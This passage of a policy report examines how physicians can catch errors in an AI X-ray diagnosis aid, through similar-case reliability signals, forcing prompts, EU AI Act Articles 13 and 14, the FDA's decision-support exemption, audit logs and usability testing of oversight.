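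Miller limits his proposal to decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. He has in mind decisions that people make infrequently. The proposal would therefore suit a hospital team planning a difficult operation but not an emergency physician reading her thirtieth X-ray of the shift, even though the stakes for the patient may be just as high.

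### The aid's record on similar patients

A physician could also decide when to think harder if she knew where the aid tends to fail. The aid's overall accuracy helps little because it is the same for every patient. A local reliability signal instead shows how often the aid was right in similar past cases.

Suppose the aid is right for 82% of all patients but was right for only 11 of the last 20 elderly patients who had a hazy lung and were taking steroids. The displayed 82% can still be well calibrated, because better results in other patients offset the poor ones in this group. For the woman with heart failure, the chance that the advice is wrong is 45% rather than 18%.

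This can change whether a check is worth the effort. If a check corrects half of all errors and an error does a harm of 100, the expected gain from checking rises from 0.18 × 0.5 × 100 = 9 to 0.45 × 0.5 × 100 = 22.5. A physician who would have skipped a check that takes effort equivalent to 15 on the same scale now has good reason to make it. The signal directs her effort to a patient for whom it is more likely to be worthwhile, without showing that the diagnosis is wrong or mentioning the heart.

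None of the experiments above gave people a record of this kind. Chen and colleagues tested a display that compared the AI's past performance on the task with the user's own. It increased engagement (p = 0.009), but the evidence that it improved accuracy was weak (p = 0.092). A display of the AI's confidence in each suggestion next to an estimate of the user's own confidence improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.004). These results fit the idea that information about a single case is more useful than a general record, but groups of 18 are too small for a firm comparison. In the meal experiment, adding the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure made no significant difference.

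Small numbers also make the signal imprecise. With 11 right out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. A broader group, such as all elderly patients with a hazy lung, would give a more precise figure but might hide the problem with steroids. Someone has to choose which features make patients similar, and the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses for enough similar patients. If nobody recorded the woman's steroid use, the software would compare her with the wrong patients.

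A low figure can also cause harm. At 55%, the aid is still right more often than wrong, so a physician who rejected its advice whenever she saw that figure would discard more right diagnoses than wrong ones. She should instead use the figure as a reason to look at the case again.

### Time, irritation and rejected advice

A 30-second delay for each of 100 patients adds 50 minutes. The intensive care doctors in the sepsis experiment spent about 80 seconds on each patient, so the same delay would have added more than a third to their time.

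Suppose a physician responded to the wait as people in the meal experiment responded to the forcing designs. She would correct about 3 more of the aid's 18 wrong diagnoses, because the share of right answers in that experiment rose by 19 points when the advice was wrong. But if her accuracy also fell by 5 points when the advice was right, she would get about 4 more of the other 82 cases wrong. The hospital would then have spent 50 minutes for no gain. The 5-point loss is only a rough estimate from a task about food, and physicians may be better at choosing which advice to reject. Still, the possible loss is a reason to count rejected good advice as carefully as accepted bad advice when testing such a design.

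These displays will always take some time, because they are meant to make the user think. Fischer and colleagues accept that questions interrupt work but argue that the interruption is justified when a decision could change someone's life. This argument justifies a waiting screen less well than a question, because a physician can spend a 30-second wait thinking about her next patient.

Irritation is a more practical threat, because people find ways around software that annoys them. The orthopaedic experts told Fischer and colleagues that questions should help without irritating. The surgeon suggested adding a short reason for each question. A physician might more readily accept a question about other causes of haze if it came with a note that the aid sometimes confuses heart failure with pneumonia.

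Experienced staff could also find the questions patronising. When Fischer and colleagues presented sample questions for schools to a research group, one member remarked that teachers already ask themselves very similar ones. Asking again may catch an occasional lapse, but it tells a good teacher little that is new. The questions are likely to be most welcome to users who have no routine of their own for questioning the advice. Another education researcher said that teachers feel a need to be more critical of the software but don't know how.

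Miller has a deeper objection to designs meant to replace intuition with slow analysis. He cites research in which intuition did significantly better than step-by-step hypothesis testing at diagnosing digestive diseases. He says experts use intuition to find the likely options and then examine whether each would work. Asking a radiologist to justify every impression could make her worse at the part of the job she does best, while asking her to check one alternative would interfere less.

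Prompts may also become less effective with repetition. In the meal experiment, people used each design for only 13 meals, in a session of about 15 minutes. Participants in the diabetes experiment answered 20 questions. A physician might see the same prompt thousands of times in a year. She could learn to use the delay to read her messages, or enter "heart failure" as the alternative for every hazy lung without looking at the heart. The experiments were too short to show how quickly this would happen, but a hospital could find out by comparing how often prompts lead physicians to change a diagnosis in the first month and in the sixth.

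Using prompts sparingly should reduce all of these drawbacks. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the few cases where software predicts that it will substantially improve the decision, and Spillner and colleagues suggest asking for a first answer only when the AI's confidence is low. A trigger based on confidence might not work for the woman with heart failure, because 82% looks fairly high. A poor record on similar patients would be a better trigger. The software could then ask for a second look at every elderly patient who takes steroids and has a hazy lung, however high its confidence.

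## Laws that count on an informed reviewer

A hospital can choose a display that makes its physicians recheck a decision aid's advice, but the law also governs some of what the aid shows. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of certain systems to give users enough information to oversee them. In the United States, some medical software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, professionals can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

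### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act gives duties to the provider, usually the company that developed a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For the X-ray aid, the deployer is the hospital. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover, among other things:

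- the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could change that accuracy
- its performance for particular groups of people, when appropriate
- any technical features that help to explain its output, where applicable
- the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs

The instructions for the X-ray aid might include a warning that the model is less accurate when patients are lying down. But the instructions go to the hospital, so the physician on shift may never read them. Article 13 also includes the words "where applicable", so it does not plainly require a heat map or any other explanation of a single diagnosis.

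*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, concerns the people who oversee the system. The provider must supply it in a way that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

1. Understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice in place of one's own checking.
3. Interpret its output correctly, with the help of the available tools.
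4. Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The provider can build oversight measures into the software, such as a 30-second wait, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a training course for physicians.

The second item is the weakest. A physician can know about automation bias and still accept a decision aid's "pneumonia, 82%" without questioning it at the end of a shift. Teaching clinicians about bias also seems to help less than prompting them as they decide.

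Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum work. If each person independently rejected half of the false matches, a quarter would get through. The real figure would probably be higher, because two people comparing the same pair of similar faces will often make the same mistake.

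### Delays and possible exemptions

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The original Act would have applied in full by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026, partly because the technical standards providers would use to comply were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to products already covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The X-ray aid would probably belong to the second group, as a medical device.

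It might also be exempt from some of the duties. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, the Commission can now exempt medical devices from a requirement of the Act if device law already imposes the same standard. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a proposal to revise the device laws that would go further. Medical AI would remain within the Act but would no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements, unless the Commission later reinstated some of them.

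Providers have little official guidance on the two articles. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, described in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, cover which systems count as high-risk and the separate transparency duties in Article 50. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human Oversight Guideline* on Article 14, which refers to a 2024 version of the Act.

### The American exemption

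American law uses explanation as a way out of regulation. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two officials of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), list the four conditions that such software must meet:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment.
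2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The X-ray aid fails the first condition, so it remains a device however well it shows how it works. A program that used only the radiologist's written report and the patient's symptoms and blood results could meet all four conditions. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers also remains a device, because the exemption depends on the user's expertise.

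The FDA interprets the conditions in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from 29 January and is not binding, so developers may meet the fourth condition in another way. The FDA recommends that they disclose four kinds of information:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
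- how the developers built and tested it, in plain language, including the data they used and any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely
- relevant facts about the individual patient, and anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted inputs

The first three can appear in the labelling, so a physician may not see them while treating a patient. The fourth belongs in the output, and it could help the woman with heart failure. If the software showed "current medicines: no data" next to the diagnosis, her physician might ask about steroids. That would work only if the developers had included medicines among the inputs.

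The FDA also says that understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient will help a professional review the recommendation. One of its examples is software that matches a patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline. A physician can check that match one criterion at a time, much as MYCIN's users could check a rule, but can't do the same with a neural network, which has no such list of criteria.

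To avoid information overload, the guidance recommends putting the most relevant information first and making further detail available. The apartment study suggested a similar staged display but did not test it.

### Decisions without time for a review

In the FDA's view, software does not meet the fourth condition if it supports critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The agency's guidance says that automation bias can lead a physician to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software did not prompt her. It also says that the bias increases in urgent situations, citing a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings.

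Several examples in the guidance show where the FDA draws the line:

| FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart attacks and similar events | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

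An alarm for stroke or sepsis is also a device. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". The decision to give antibiotics to a breathless patient in an emergency department could plausibly be classed as time-critical or not.

A physician who has time to review a program's advice can still miss an error in it, although a hurried one may not review it at all. The people pricing apartments were in no hurry and still missed large mistakes. The condition also concerns the software's intended use, so a hospital could use a program in a hurry even if its developer had described it as a tool for unhurried planning.

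### Which steps the rules secure

Both rules help with some of the steps by which an explanation could lead a user to override wrong advice, but rely on the remaining steps happening without help.

| Step | EU AI Act | FDA's fourth condition |
|---|---|---|
| The error leaves a visible trace | Assumed for the single case; instructions describe general limits | Partly secured, because the output should show missing or corrupted inputs |
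| The user attends to it | Assumed | Assumed, though the guidance favours short displays and excludes urgent decisions |
| The user understands it | The provider must make correct interpretation possible | The guidance recommends plain language and inputs the user can understand |
| The user compares it with her own knowledge | Assumed | Assumed |
| The user notices the fault | Assumed, with awareness of automation bias as an aid | Assumed |
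| The user changes the decision | The power to override is secured, the willingness is assumed | The software must leave the decision to her; her willingness is assumed |

In experiments, users often failed at the steps these laws assume. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, for example, a biased model misled clinicians even when its heat maps had faults the researchers thought were obvious.

Training could help with understanding and noticing, but the 2026 amendments weakened the Act's general duty to train. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. According to the European Union's explanation of the change, they now have to take measures to support staff in developing that knowledge. The stricter duty was a burden, particularly for small companies.

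### Disclosure for buyers, auditors and courts

The best defence of these laws is that disclosure has uses that do not depend on a physician catching an error in the moment, such as helping hospitals decide which product to buy. A recital of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says that deployers should be able to evaluate how a high-risk system functions and understand its strengths and limitations. A hospital with many elderly patients could compare two products' accuracy for that group before buying either, and then validate the better one on its own records.

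Another use is audit. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that providers of high-risk systems must still monitor them after sale and register them in an EU database. Logs can also reveal a failure of oversight that no single case would show. Suppose a hospital finds from confirmed diagnoses that the X-ray aid is wrong for 18 of every 100 patients, while its records show that physicians depart from the aid's diagnosis for only 5. Even if all 5 departures were justified, physicians accepted at least 13 wrong diagnoses. The hospital can work this out without knowing why any physician agreed, as long as it keeps both the aid's output and the final decisions.

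Disclosure also helps to establish who is responsible. Public bodies and some private companies must assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* says the assessment must describe the human oversight measures and what the organisation will do if a risk materialises. This duty applies to systems listed in Annex III, so it would not normally cover the X-ray aid. Where it does apply, an investigator could later compare the promised oversight with what staff did.

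These are good reasons to disclose accuracy, limits, training data and logs, but much weaker reasons to put a heat map next to every diagnosis. A buyer or auditor learns more from results on a thousand patients than from heat maps.

Disclosure can also move blame to the wrong person. If the instructions mention on page 40 that the aid sometimes confuses heart failure with pneumonia, the provider can say it warned the hospital, and the hospital can say its physician was free to override the advice. The physician may then be blamed for an error she had little chance of catching.

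### Testing oversight with real users

A regulator could ask for evidence that people use the information they receive to catch errors. The FDA's guidance says that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to find out whether they meet the fourth condition, but such a test might show only that physicians can find and understand the information. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but it does not specify how a provider should demonstrate this.

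Ben Green criticised policies of human oversight in a 2022 paper. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises his proposal to make institutions justify and evaluate an AI system, then submit their plans for democratic review and approval. This could stop an agency from using a person's signature as its only safeguard. Democratic review suits a county's child welfare score better than one hospital's choice of X-ray software.

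New designs need the same scrutiny as old ones. For example, Fischer and colleagues offer reflection questions to support the oversight that the AI Act requires, but these questions have not been tested.

In a direct test, the intended users would review realistic cases, some with wrong advice. One group would see the display the developer plans to sell, and another would see only the aid's diagnosis. The regulator would compare how much wrong advice each group corrected and how much right advice it rejected. The heat maps in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues would not have passed, because they brought no clear improvement when the model was biased.

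Such a test would be demanding but feasible. Suppose physicians who see only the diagnosis correct 50% of wrong advice, and the regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% at the usual significance level. Each group then needs about 93 decisions with wrong advice. If the aid is wrong 18% of the time, that means about 520 decisions per group, or 1,040 in total, which is 40 cases for each of 26 physicians. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same physician tend to be similar. Making half of the advice wrong would cut the total to about 370 decisions, but so many errors would probably make physicians more suspicious than they are at work.

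The result would apply to the display and training that the physicians had during the test. The AI Act lets providers leave some oversight measures to the deployer, so a hospital that trains its staff differently could get different results. The hospital could run a smaller version of the test with its own physicians after several months of use, when the display is no longer new to them.
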